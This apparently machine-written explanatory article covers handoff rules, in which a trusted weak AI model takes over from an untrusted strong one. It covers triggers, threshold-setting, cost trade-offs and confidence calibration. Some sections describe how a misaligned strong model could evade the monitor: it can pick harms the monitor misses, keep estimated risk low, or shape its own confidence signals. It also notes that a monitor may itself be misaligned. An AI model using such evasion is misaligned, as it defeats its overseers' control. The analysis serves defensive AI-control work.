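# When a trusted weak model should take over from an untrusted strong one

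## What a handoff rule is and who must be trusted

A handoff rule determines, during a task, which of two AI models produces the next piece of output. It is useful when developers have a highly capable model that might do harm, called the strong model, and a less capable one that they trust more, called the weak model. A handoff happens when the weak model produces the next piece instead of the strong one.

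Suppose a web shop uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair its login page. The strong model rewrites the function that checks passwords, then starts on the code that keeps customers logged in. A separate program scores every edit before it takes effect, and the new edit scores high enough to set off an alarm. The agent software discards the edit and has the weak model write that part instead. If the edit was harmless, this is a false alarm, and the shop has exchanged good code for code that is probably worse. If the edit would have let strangers into customers' accounts, the handoff prevented that. A miss occurs when a harmful edit sets off no alarm and goes live.

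Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar handoff. According to OpenAI, an automated check may hold up a request that looks like a cybersecurity or biological risk, and the user can then retry it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. In Codex the user decides whether to switch, whereas the switch away from Claude Fable 5 is automatic by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

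Every handoff rule has a trigger, a threshold and a fallback. The trigger is the signal that the system watches, the threshold is the value at which the handoff happens, and the fallback is whatever takes over. Write x for the task so far, S(x) and W(x) for the outputs of the strong and the weak model, t(x) for the value of the trigger and τ for the threshold. The rule is then:

output = S(x) if t(x) < τ, and W(x) if t(x) ≥ τ

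If a trigger falls as danger rises, the inequalities are reversed. Lowering τ in the rule above catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. Chow's rule, a classic result on when a classifier should decline to answer, gives the best value of τ in simple cases.

The fallback does not have to be a model. Codex withholds the response when its check finds that the response is not safe to provide. But a refusal leaves the whole task undone, so the reason to hand over to a weak model instead is that it may still finish the task. Usefulness measures how much work still gets done, as the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. Handing over to a simpler, trusted system is an older idea than language models. In the Simplex architecture for physical control systems, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one.

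### Tokens, actions and whole requests

A handoff can replace a single token, a single action or the answer to a whole request. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a language model reads and writes, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the model gives every token v in the vocabulary a score z(v), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

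P(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u

The model outputs this whole distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that choosing one token from it is a separate operation, called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 is chosen 45% of the time. Most systems adjust the distribution before sampling, for instance by removing the least probable tokens. Two common measures of how sure the model is at a given step are the probability of its top token and the entropy, −Σ P(v) log P(v). Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

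Each chosen token joins the text on which every later probability depends, so replacing one token can change the rest of an answer. Aboulalaâ notes that if 3% of the probability at each step sits on implausible tokens, a sample of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one of them, and one can be enough to derail what follows. He also points out that a highly probable token is typical but not necessarily correct. For example, an insecure way of storing passwords that thousands of programmers have used may well be the most probable continuation of a file.

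In a token-level handoff, one model computes its distribution over the next token and the system checks the trigger. If the trigger fires, the other model continues from the text so far. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such schemes. In some, control returns after one token. In R-Stitch, it returns when the entropy has fallen again. Switching at the token level can greatly reduce how much the large model writes. One method, R2R, matches the quality of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while using that model for only 5% of the tokens and a model with 1.5 billion for the rest. Routing whole queries, by comparison, sends around 40% of them to the large model. These figures reflect where a text is difficult to generate, and harm may be distributed differently. For example, a backdoor in a program can depend on one character,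 or on twenty lines that each look harmless.

Coding agents offer a natural larger unit, the action, which is a single edit, command, or message. The system can inspect an action before carrying it out, which is hard to do with part of a word. A handoff between actions also requires deciding what the second model inherits. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) always gives the second model the code with all the first model's edits, but varies whether it also gets the full transcript, a summary, or no account of the earlier work. The study is about how well one model continues another's work, but the options matter for safety too. An untrusted strong model controls the text of its transcript and of any summary it writes. Dropping both leaves the weak model with another model's unfinished program and no explanation of it.

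The simplest handoff to build gives the weak model the whole request. It needs no access to the strong model's probabilities, and it can be triggered before the strong model has written anything. But the system loses everything the strong model would have contributed to that request, including the parts that gave no cause for concern.

### Passing work up and passing it down

Most research on switching between models concerns the opposite direction. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first and passes hard cases to a large, expensive one. *GATEKEEPER* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in the same form as above: the system keeps the small model's answer if that model's confidence reaches τ, and otherwise uses the large model's. Disagreement can also trigger the switch. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), several small models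 answer the same question, and the large model takes over when their answers differ in meaning. That cascade matched or beat the large model's quality with 40% of its compute.

These results are more useful for deciding how to switch between models than for judging the consequences of switching. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model will probably share the large model's errors, while the large model avoids many of the small one's. Under that assumption, an unnecessary handoff to the large model wastes computing time but doesn't make the answer worse. A handoff made for safety goes from the strong model to the weaker one, so every unnecessary handoff risks a worse answer. A missed handoff can also result in a harmful output, rather than just a wrong answer that a better model would have got right.

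*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a cascade that saves money because the small model can finish many of the tasks alone. If most tasks were hard, the saving would disappear, and the operator would pay for the small model's failed attempts as well as the large model's work. A safety trigger that fires on most tasks creates the reverse problem. The operator gets roughly the weak model's usefulness but also pays for the strong model's unused work.

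Learning a good trigger is also difficult, because nobody observes what the other model would have done. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), which trains a rule for passing an agent's work up to a stronger model, notes that a label of "do not hand off" can mean either that the first model is doing fine or that the task is beyond the second model as well. Designers of a rule for handing work down to a weaker model need to know both whether the strong model's output would have done harm and whether the weak model could have done the job.

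### Three reasons for distrust

The strong model might introduce a security hole into the code that keeps the web shop's customers logged in because it overlooked something, because a dishonest employee asked for it, or because it was pursuing an aim that its developers never intended. The edit could be identical in all three cases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, distinguishes mistakes, misuse and misalignment by who, if anyone, is the adversary. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly"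 is meant broadly here, and covers a bias the model picked up in training as well as harm it doesn't try to hide. The cases can also mix, as when a misaligned system enlists a malicious person.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups risks differently, with malicious use in one category and both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. Splitting risks by whether there is an adversary is more useful for a handoff rule, because only an adversary can adapt to the trigger, though the report's categories may suit a survey of risks. According to Shah and colleagues, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk where there is no adversary.

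Evidence about one reason for distrust therefore does not carry over to another without an argument. If a coding model's confidence drops in tests wherever its code has bugs, a trigger based on low confidence would catch many mistakes. But those tests are no reason to expect low confidence when a user asks for malicious software and the model is good at writing it. They are even weaker evidence about a model with aims of its own, because that model produces the probabilities the trigger uses. A monitor that scores users' requests, however well it detects misuse, will miss harm that originates with the model when the request is innocent.

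Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that does what people ask is also more useful to a criminal. Their argument is about future systems with general intelligence, and they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

Some evidence from accidental vulnerabilities does apply to deliberate ones. A test that runs the finished code and looks for a vulnerability works the same way whoever introduced it. But the test's success rate on accidental vulnerabilities probably overstates how well it catches deliberate ones, since an adversary can favour the kinds that the test misses.

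### What trust covers

A trusted weak model is one we assume will not cause harm on purpose. It can still make many mistakes, and users can still try to misuse it. OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards when someone retries a Codex request with Luna.

One possible justification for the assumption is what Shah and colleagues call an inability argument, in which tests of a model's capabilities indicate that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They warn that this argument may soon stop applying to the most advanced models. It should apply for longer to a model that developers deliberately keep weak. The argument covers only severe harm, though, and it doesn't show that the model will behave well. The less a model can do, the easier it is to trust, but the poorer its work will be after a handoff.

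*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) shows that handing off to an aligned model, one trained to follow instructions helpfully and safely, can make the output worse. In the rule it tested, a model without safety training writes the text, and the aligned model supplies the next token whenever the first model's top probability falls below a threshold. In some pairs the aligned model was much smaller, with 1 to 2 billion parameters against 8 or 9 billion. Results varied widely across nine models and six benchmarks, and many pairs did worse than the first model alone. Performance tended to suffer once the aligned model wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the aligned model often struggles at the same difficult places as the first, and that each bad token it supplies makes the first model uncertain again, which triggers another handoff. Capping the aligned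 model's share at 15% made the difficult pairs do even worse, which suggests that the problem is the quality of its tokens.

Using a handoff rule means trusting the weak model, and also trusting that the handoff software and whatever computes the trigger work as intended. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may be misaligned and fail to report what it sees. This is a concern in AI control, the set of measures meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model works against its overseers. Handoff rules can be among those measures, but they can also help against honest mistakes and misuse.

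The four main kinds of trigger place trust in different parts of the system. A confidence trigger fires when a model's own probabilities indicate that it is unsure, so if that model is the strong one, the trigger relies on evidence from the untrusted model. A suspicion score is a separate monitor's estimate of how likely a request or an output is to be harmful. A disagreement trigger fires when the two models would act differently enough at the same point, so its reliability depends partly on the weak model's competence. With audits on a fixed budget, a person or a resource-intensive checking process carefully examines a fraction of the outputs, and the weak model takes over where the check finds harm.

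## Setting the threshold: usefulness lost against harm prevented

Setting the threshold of a handoff rule means deciding how much of the strong model's work to give up for each harm prevented. Researchers first studied a version of this choice in character-recognition machines that could leave unclear characters unread.

### Chow's rule and its version for two models

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, should reject an input instead of answering. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and reject otherwise.

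*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. It answers the same way whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A trigger therefore doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the threshold, though even that can be difficult. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

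Chow's rule also charges the same c whatever happens to the rejected case afterwards. In a handoff, the cost of discarding the first model's answer depends on how well the second model does. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two models. If calling the second model costs c, the system should hand over a case when:

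P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

If c = 0.1, a first model with a 40% chance of being right should keep the case when the second model's chance is 45%, but a first model with an 80% chance should hand it over when the second model's chance is 99%.

Most cascades look only at the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this does as well as the full rule if the second model's advantage is largest where the first model is least likely to be right. That condition holds, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case, but it can fail when the second model is a specialist. If the web shop's weak model writes page layouts well and encryption code badly, and the strong model is least sure about encryption, a confidence trigger sends the weak model the work it does worst. Confidence is also a poor guide when the correct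 answers are partly random, because both models then do no better than chance and a handoff gains nothing. Confidence estimates learned on one kind of data may also be unreliable on another.

One remedy is to compare both models' confidence, which requires running the second model on every case. In a cascade built to save money, the second model is the expensive one, so this would cancel the savings. In a safety handoff it is the cheap one, so the operator can probably afford it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, made this comparison token by token in translation and summarisation. They got better quality for the same number of handoffs than when they used only the first model's confidence, though they note that such estimates are only as accurate as the two models' calibration.

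### Putting a price on harm

The rules so far count errors, but a harmful output can be much worse than an ordinary error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the two-model rule for any measure of loss. The first model hands over when its expected loss exceeds the second model's by at least c. To use this rule for safety, the operator has to express harm and useful work in the same unit.

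Let H be the number of completed tasks that the operator would give up to prevent one harm. The strong model completes a task with probability a and causes harm with probability p, so releasing its output is worth a − pH on average. The weak model completes the task with probability b and causes harm with probability q, so a handoff is worth b − qH. If the weak model costs almost nothing to run, the handoff is better when:

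p − q > (a − b)/H

If the weak model's harm is negligible, q drops out and the system should hand over when p > (a − b)/H. With a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and H = 30, the threshold is 0.3/30, or 1%. At that threshold, handing over loses 0.3 of a completed task on average, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of a harm as bad as losing 30 tasks.

A wider capability gap raises the threshold. The threshold would be 2% if the weak model could complete only 30% of tasks, and a third of 1% if it could complete 80%. By this formula, an operator who installs a better strong model and keeps the old weak one should accept more risk on each task. But a more capable model can probably also do more damage, which raises H and lowers the threshold.

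Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes a classic model by Pauker and Kassirer, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives this probability as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy patient and P is the profit from treating a sick one. With L = 0.3 and P = 30, the threshold is 0.99%. This is slightly below 1% because the medical formula counts the loss only for healthy patients. The equivalent for AI models is to count the weak model's poorer work only where the strong model would have done no harm.

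It is easy to count H twice. Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that people often measure costs and benefits from different baselines. An operator who subtracts H for every miss and also adds H for every harm caught makes this mistake, and sets the threshold at half what it should be.

The threshold should also vary with the task. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank earns 2% of a legitimate card payment that it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in customer annoyance if it was legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. For the web shop, H is much larger for code that checks passwords than for code that sets the colour of a button, so a single threshold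 will be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose the strong model receives 10,000 tasks, and its output would cause harm in 100 of them if released. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. The weak model takes over all 585 flagged tasks and does no harm.

On its own, the strong model would solve 90% of the 9,900 legitimate tasks, or 8,910. With the handoff rule, it would solve 90% of the 9,405 it keeps, and the weak model would solve 60% of the 495 handed over by false alarms, for a total of about 8,762. The last column below subtracts 30 tasks for every harm.

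| | Legitimate tasks solved | Harms released | Net value at H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 8,910 | 100 | 5,910 |
| Weak model alone | 5,940 | 0 | 5,940 |
| Strong model with handoffs | 8,762 | 10 | 8,462 |

Without a monitor, the two models are almost equally good choices, because the average risk of 1% equals the threshold. The monitor makes the combination much better than either model alone, because it separates tasks with a 15% risk from tasks with a risk of about 0.1%.

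Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, or about 15%. That is accurate enough here because each harm prevented is worth 30 tasks and each false alarm loses 0.3 of a task, so one correct flag makes up for 100 wrong ones.

This arithmetic depends on how common harm is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of the break-in records, that share would fall to about 58%. If it caught all of them but wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, the share would fall to around 2%. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate affects the share of correct alarms far more than the detection rate does.

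Axelsson worried mainly that security staff would learn to ignore the alarms. Studies of people running power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. An automatic handoff avoids this problem, because software responds to the five-hundredth false alarm exactly as it did to the first, but false alarms still reduce the number of tasks completed. If only one of the 10,000 tasks would end in harm, the same monitor would still raise about 500 false alarms, losing 150 completed tasks. On average it would prevent 0.9 harms, worth 27 tasks. The handoffs would then be worthwhile only if H were above about 167.

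A monitor's scores also overstate the risk when harm is rarer in use than in the training data. This is common because developers often add harmful examples until these make up a large share of the data. Elkan derived a formula that corrects the scores, provided that only the frequency of harm differs between training and use. If half of the training examples were harmful and one task in 100 is harmful in use, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. An operator who set the threshold at a score of 0.01 without this correction would hand over tasks with a real risk as low as one in 10,000.

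### The trade-off curve

The monitor catches 90% of harms at a 5% false alarm rate under just one threshold setting. The operator can plot the harms prevented against the usefulness lost at every threshold to get a trade-off curve, which runs from using only the strong model to using only the weak one. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare cascades with a similar graph, the deferral curve, which shows the error rate at each rate of handoffs.

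With a good trigger, the curve rises steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to harmful outputs, and then flattens. The value of H determines where to stop. In the example, one more percentage point of false alarms means 99 more unnecessary handoffs, which lose about 30 tasks, while one more percentage point of harms caught prevents one harm, which is also worth 30 tasks. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra point of false alarms catches at least one extra point of harms.

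The curve is also the fairest way to compare two triggers. A trigger that prevents more harm than another at every level of lost usefulness is better whatever H is, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on H.

People can disagree a lot about H and still choose the same system. In the example, the handoff rule beats both models on their own for any H between about 1.7 and 282. Below that range, the harms are too minor to justify the false alarms. Above it, even tasks the monitor does not flag are too risky for the strong model, so the weak model should do everything. For most people, a catastrophe would fall above the range, since few would accept one in exchange for 282 finished coding tasks.

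Some operators will not want to name a value of H. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses an alternative in which they cap the error rate among accepted answers and then accept as many answers as the cap allows. A handoff rule could similarly keep as much of the strong model's work as possible while allowing at most one harmful output per 1,000 released. Setting a cap still implies a trade-off between usefulness and harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of cases handed over has the same effect as applying a fixed penalty to each handoff. The same reasoning applies to a limit on the number of audits.

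### What past data can guarantee

Operators do not know p, so they have to set the threshold using past cases with known outcomes. Statistical methods can then give a guarantee, but often a weak one. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked small models to state their confidence in each answer. For each possible threshold, Shen counted the errors among the answers with confidence above it on 200 test questions, then calculated the highest plausible true error rate. Only three of 22 combinations of model and task had a threshold that kept this rate to 20% or less, and none had one that kept it to 10%.

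An operator who wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of released outputs are harmful needs a sample of 299 released outputs with no harmful ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the required sample to 2,995.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies this approach to a similar pair of models. The Primary model might aim at helpfulness, and the more cautious Guardian model at safety. The Primary scores every possible action. If the highest-scoring action leads all the others by more than a margin λ, the system takes it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among the actions within λ of the top score. To set λ, the operator uses past cases to measure the average safety loss at each margin, as estimated by the Guardian, and picks the smallest margin that keeps this loss, plus a small correction for sample size, within a budget. A few hundred cases are enough to keep the average loss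 on new cases within the budget too.

The guarantee requires that past and future cases be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. It also applies only to the average. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a single threshold for text classification in many languages met its 90% target overall by exceeding it in languages with plenty of data and missing it in difficult ones. A separate threshold for each language met the target in all of them, but the share of work sent to human reviewers varied widely between languages. Similarly, a coding monitor could meet its target across all edits and still fail on most edits to login code.

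Handoffs can make the threshold's calibration less accurate. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent that passes uncertain steps from a small model to a large one, with a threshold calibrated on runs by the small model alone. Once the large model takes over some steps, the small model encounters different situations, its uncertainty changes, and the number of handoffs drifts slightly from the target. The paper suggests recalibrating during a trial run with handoffs switched on.

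### When an opponent chooses the cases

An adversary has a strong incentive to make future cases unlike past ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. A classifier that is normally wrong once in a million cases is then wrong on every case the adversary submits.

In the 10,000-task example, the monitor misses 10% of harms. If the harms are accidental, it is reasonable to expect a similar rate over the next 10,000 tasks. But if the strong model is hostile and can tell which kinds of harmful output escape the monitor, all 100 harms could be of those kinds. With the false alarms continuing as well, the net value would fall to about 5,762, which is less than either model achieves alone. A hostile model could also cause more than 100 harms.

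Under the threshold formula, a released output has an expected harm of at most a − b as long as the estimate of p is correct, so releasing it is worth at least as much as handing over. The combined system then does no worse on average than the weak model alone. A hostile model can remove this protection by producing outputs that are almost certain to do harm but whose estimated p stays below 1%.

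Some guarantees do hold in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues let an adversary who knows the classifier and all its training data choose any test cases. Their algorithm receives these cases, without the correct answers, before it selects which ones to answer. It searches for alternative classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on many of the new cases, and it declines to answer wherever they disagree. It makes few errors on the adversary's cases and refuses few ordinary ones. It may refuse a large share of the adversary's cases, but in a handoff rule that would only mean that the weak model handles more cases during an attack.

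These conditions are hard for an AI agent to meet, though. The algorithm needs a whole batch of cases before it answers any of them, whereas an agent usually has to carry out one action before it chooses the next. The proof also covers only classifiers of limited complexity, and Goldwasser and colleagues tested the method on handwritten letters. They suggest running it after the fact, for instance once a day, to find suspicious groups of cases that looked normal individually. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that may abstain has to trade ordinary performance against robustness, whatever algorithm is used to determine when it abstains.

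Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, measured how much accuracy is lost by defending a rule that assigns each case to one of several models or experts. They showed that small changes to the input can make such a rule choose the wrong one. In an image-recognition test, such attacks cut a standard rule's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. The paper's defence, SARD, trains the rule against the worst small change to each input. With SARD, accuracy fell to 67.0% without an attack but rose to 49.8% under attack.

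Under certain technical conditions, SARD guarantees that better training brings the rule closer to the one with the lowest possible worst-case loss. That loss may still be high, as the fall of 17 points suggests. The guarantee also covers only changes up to a fixed size, and assumes that they leave the experts' own answers unchanged. A hostile strong model would meet neither restriction, because it can write any output and is itself one of the models the rule chooses between.

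### Three questions for every trigger

None of these guarantees covers a hostile strong model, so anyone comparing triggers has to consider how hard each one is for such a model to defeat. Three questions help with this.

Triggers differ in how much of their signal comes from the strong model. In Overman and Bayati's system, the Primary's own scores decide whether the Guardian steps in, so a hostile Primary would control the whole signal. At the other extreme, a monitor that reads only the user's request uses nothing that the strong model has written. Most triggers fall in between, such as a separate monitor that reads code that the strong model wrote.

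To avoid a handoff, the strong model may need information about where the threshold is, which harmful outputs the monitor misses, or what the weak model would have written. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an adversary that knows everything, which is safe for a proof but may be too pessimistic for a particular system. The operator partly controls how much information the strong model gets by deciding whether to show it the results of earlier handoffs.

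A trigger can reduce harm without ever firing if the strong model has to do less damage to avoid a handoff. Suppose the only harmful outputs that escape the monitor do a tenth of the usual damage. If the strong model restricts itself to these, all 100 harms in the example get through, but together they do as much harm as losing 300 completed tasks, the same as the 10 full-sized harms that the monitor missed before. If the model can avoid a handoff without reducing the damage it does, the trigger offers no protection against deliberate harm, however well it catches honest mistakes.

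## Handing over when a model is unsure

A language model computes probabilities for every token it writes, so triggering a handoff when its confidence is low takes almost no extra compute. This trigger is useful if the model's confidence tends to be low where a handoff would help. That is true of some models and some kinds of error, and it depends heavily on the model's training.

### Four measures of confidence

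The usual measures of uncertainty about a single token are the probability of the top token and the entropy, and they can disagree. If a model gives 50% to each of two tokens, the entropy is about 0.69 nats. If it gives 50% to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 500 others, the top probability is the same but the entropy is about 3.8 nats. Neither measure shows whether the choice matters. A coding model may split its probability between two variable names that would work equally well.

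For a whole answer y to a request x, the system has to combine many token probabilities into one number. The obvious way is to add up their logarithms, which gives the log-probability of the sequence:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens has a length bias. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers look uncertain whatever their quality. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a total probability of 37%. An answer of ten tokens with 0.95 each has 60%, although the model was less sure of every token in it. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens can overcorrect. In a test of French-to-English translation, using this average led to too many handovers of short outputs.

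Both versions can also hide a single doubtful token. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of code. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to 199 of them and 0.2 to the one that names the function protecting passwords. The average is still about 0.99 per token. Gupta and colleagues therefore also ranked answers by quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest one. The lowest probability worked well for finding repeated phrases and garbled characters, but no single quantile worked best on every task. Of these methods, a small network trained on several quantiles was the most consistent.

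The fourth measure is the confidence that the model states as a number along with its answer. This can be used even if the provider shows only text. In Shen's tests, however, the number barely varied. Its median was between 80 and 100 out of 100 for every model and task, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose towards the confidence that all the models stated.

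That helps explain why so few of Shen's combinations of model and task had a threshold that met the 20% error limit. One combination that met it could keep just 44% of its answers. Thresholds also transferred badly between tasks. When Shen set them on school science questions and applied them to questions about common misconceptions, error rates with the raw scores exceeded the limit for all five models tested, by up to 31 percentage points. An operator who wants a guarantee of this kind therefore needs fresh test cases for every model and every type of work.

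### Nudging: handing over one word at a time

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a confidence trigger to make a large model follow instructions without training it to do so. The strong model is a base model, trained to predict text but not to answer requests. The weak model is usually 7 to 14 times smaller but has been trained to answer them.

The strong model proposes a run of tokens. The software finds the first position where the top probability is below a threshold, keeps everything before it and discards the rest. The weak model then supplies one word, and the strong model continues from there. Using whole words makes it easier to combine models that split text into tokens differently. At each handoff, the weak model also drafts a few tokens ahead. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the software adds it and stops.

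In one example, the problem is to work out how many of 43 children missed the cut for a basketball team if 26 were called back. On its own, Llama-2-70b, the strong model, answered 21. With handoffs, a smaller chat model opened the answer with a few friendly words and later inserted "So, let's". The strong model then worked through the problem in steps and reached the right answer, 17.

Fei and colleagues tested whether low confidence marks the right places to hand over by comparing large base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. They called a position alignment-related if the trained version's preferred token was not among the base model's top three. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of positions overall. In one test on maths problems, the two versions disagreed more than 90% of the time where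 that probability was below 0.1.

The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge, with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4.

| Model family | Strong base model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with handoffs | Large model trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

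The two models together outperformed either model alone in every model family. The weak model wrote only about 10% of the tokens, and results changed little for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. With Llama-2, the handoffs added about 15% overhead to running the large model.

These handoffs improved the output because the weak model had learned to follow instructions and the strong model had not. Most of the words the weak model supplied were formatting or transitions, such as "Great" or "1.", while the strong model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. Replacing the weak model with a larger one hardly helped, but using a larger strong model helped a lot. A strong model in commercial use has normally learned to follow instructions already, so a weak model has much less to add. Gan and colleagues tested a similar rule on more pairs of models and found that it often made the output worse.

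In this paper, Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, which they distinguish from conforming to human values. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many harmful tokens a threshold of 0.5 would catch. They did find that handoffs made base models' answers safer on a set of safety prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. This is probably partly because the first few words of an answer often determine whether it will be a refusal. But a security hole in the web shop's login code would be in the content, which the strong model mostly writes.

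The method relies on the strong model being unsure exactly where it needs guidance. This is plausible for a base model, which has not been trained in the behaviour that the weak model adds. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes a well-calibrated base model.

### Models trained to be right

Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. The reward is the same whether the model was 51% or 99% sure, so it doesn't encourage the model to express doubt.

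In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in this way to answer multiple-choice questions and to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured the probability of the decision token, which gives the final choice. Training raised accuracy, but most decision tokens still had a probability close to 1, whether the choice was right or wrong. A trigger that fires when this probability is below 0.5 would almost never fire.

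The models were already this confident before the training, so reinforcement learning did not create the problem in this experiment, but it did not correct it either. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the original models, and in about 95% or more of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only favour some answers over others, and there were hardly any answers in which the model was unsure.

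A second experiment suggests that this happens because the decision token copies the conclusion of the reasoning. The researchers took questions that a model had answered confidently and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from other questions that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability would then show how clearly the text points to a choice rather than how likely the choice is to be right. A trigger based on the reasoning itself might still detect some doubt.

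Other kinds of training keep a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On commonsense questions, the smallest model was 74% accurate after reinforcement learning, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 24 percentage points on average. Training directly on the correct choices reduced that gap to 7 points, but accuracy was only 69%. Yaldiz and colleagues then changed the reinforcement learning to push the decision token towards equal probabilities whenever the answer was wrong. This kept the 74% accuracy and reduced the gap to 16 points.

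Confidence that a model states in words has similar problems. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems with standard reinforcement learning. On maths, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for all three. On other tasks, including general reasoning and factual questions, the gap barely changed for one model and grew by 9 and 14 points for the other two.

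A trigger also needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is useless. On the tasks outside maths, the AUROC fell from 0.53, 0.65 and 0.61 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.52. Lee and Lee's own training method, which penalises overconfidence, reduced the average gap on these tasks to less than 20 points, but the AUROC was still only 0.54 to 0.69.

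Long reasoning can make a model less uncertain about a wrong answer. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) studied a small reasoning model that passes uncertain answers up to a larger one. On maths problems that the small model got wrong, its uncertainty fell, on average, as it reasoned for longer. Partway through, the uncertainty was high enough to trigger a handoff, but by the end it had dropped below the threshold, so the system accepted the wrong answer.

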